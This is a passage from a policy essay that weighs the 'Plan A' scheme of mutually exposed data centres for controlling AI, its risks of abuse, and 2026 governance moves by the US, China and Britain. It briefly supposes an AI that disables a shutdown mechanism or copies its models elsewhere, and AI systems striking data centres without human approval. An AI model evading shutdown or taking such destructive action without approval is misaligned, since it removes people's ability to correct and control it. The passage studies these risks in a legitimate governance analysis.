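Destroying the data centres would not be enough, because a country with robots and chip factories could soon replace them. Plan A therefore also puts factories and robots within the rival's reach, so carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy. A later president might fear that loss more than the AI. Davidson adds that even a short hesitation could be fatal, and that the cheat might already have disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its models elsewhere.

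The scheme gets more complicated when a third power catches up. If Europe put some data centres within America's reach and some within China's, neither country could stop Europe by itself, so each would have to trust the other with its security.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as sovereign countries. He also thinks that deliberately exposed assets could tempt a government to seize them or strike first. Nuclear submarines can survive an attack, so their owners can wait, but whoever controls an exposed data centre is under pressure to use it before losing it.

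Plan A's critic worries that governments would trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might do so if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, or an unstable American president might act on impulse. But Davidson's figures suggest that China would lose ground. Which of them is right about China depends on whether the remaining compute or the rest of the economy mattered more afterwards.

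Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could eventually bomb the data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but also the last chance to notice a false alarm. If the chance of destruction by mistake were only 1% a year, over Plan A's ten years it would come to

1 − 0.99^10 = 0.096

or nearly one in ten. Withholding "continue" messages is a much better first response, because the other side can restart the chips after a mistake.

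### Power over everyone else

Whoever can switch off the world's AI chips can threaten anyone who depends on them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse central control of AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They argue that doing nothing is more dangerous, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and leave control of it to perhaps one to ten people. They would limit abuse by giving officials narrow powers, sharing control among several states and making decisions public. This argument is strong for people who expect superintelligence soon, but it should persuade others much less, because they would be accepting a definite increase in state power to prevent something they think unlikely.

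Good safeguards can also be dropped. A reader of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argued that every plan that spreads power has a similar version that leaves power with the people who carry it out, and that those people will prefer that version. For example, the United States and China could adopt Plan A without its privacy rules, and neither would have much reason to insist on privacy for the other's citizens. A writer of the plan replied that the alternatives have the same weakness, except perhaps a global moratorium, and that Plan A at least gives more companies and countries advanced AI.

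Privacy matters more as people use AI for more of their work and private decisions. By the critic's account, Plan A allows up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer AI that keeps no record of conversations. It allows up to 100 million with a weaker guarantee and up to 100 billion with no such protection. If the world reached all three caps, about one-millionth of this computing power would be fully private. The writer said the plan would still work with a much larger private share.

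*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that companies already watch their users. Before a shooter killed eight people in Canada in February, OpenAI had banned the shooter's account, and about a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to tell the authorities. The post estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries in how annoying its regulations are. That is a fair answer to claims that chip registers amount to tyranny, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about network taps, because a government that can read most of what passes through AI has more power than a company that reviews worrying accounts.

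Access to AI would also be unequal. MIRI's treaty would let only members run large AI clusters, under rules that two governments control. *Introducing Plan A* says chips will be easy to control because the companies that make them are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Governments of those states might reasonably see this arrangement as domination. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to the same idea of governing AI through compute, and criticises the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins.

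Plan A would give middle powers a share of compute when they join the deal. It would ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download, but require companies to publish their research so that others could build comparable models. Plan A expects about ten companies, in three to six countries, to have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. Scott Alexander is less confident, since a government could adopt the ban without the requirement to publish. Davidson has the opposite worry, that helping China catch up would make a Chinese victory and a global dictatorship more likely if the deal collapsed. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the danger from AI more than it would increase this risk.

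No instrument can verify an official's judgement, and people can explain away even an accurate warning. Plan A's list of possible failures includes regulators who defer to the companies they oversee and officials who approve a weak safety argument because they want to believe it.

Open research would at least let outsiders challenge the officials. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a researcher at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, describes how hard it is to judge companies whose research is secret. METR sent four leading developers a questionnaire about risk, and they answered through lawyers and communications staff. For months, only a handful of METR employees could see all the information. If research were public, scientists at rival companies could point out a violation as it happened, and the rules wouldn't have to anticipate every case. But companies would lose very valuable secrets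 and the United States would give up much of its lead, so the researcher expects governments to settle for outside audits.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

The United States and China have no agreement to inspect each other's AI chips. Governments have begun to build what could become other parts of a regime.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September, could supply the audits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting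 optimism and self-policing.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no government auditor and no common test. Part of that gap may soon close. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the year and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January. Auditors inside the leading companies would be useful under any of the four designs, but the accord sets no training limit for them to check.

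On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps. The draft also exempts technology that is already public. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk. Through the controls, Beijing would gain officials and records that it could later use to enforce a deal, but the controls would not limit training in China or let anyone else check it.

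Britain wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the prime minister's four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit. The AI Security Institute is due to propose technical standards before this month's G20 meeting in Miami.

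The compact could give more countries a voice and common rules for reporting incidents. But it would need American and Chinese approval, and Washington resists international regulation, according to a Politico report summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. One person familiar with the talks described the approach as almost a coalition of the willing. Burnham's published aims do not include tracking or limiting chips.

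The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to an actual limit. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September, and it has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that the act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. As that title suggests, critics think the list of traits already covers existing models. Even if the act passed, it could not bind China.

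In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This ban would disrupt fewer products, but officials could not enforce it by counting chips alone. Companies already use AI in their own research, so officials would have to decide how much of this use to allow and find out how much each company was doing.
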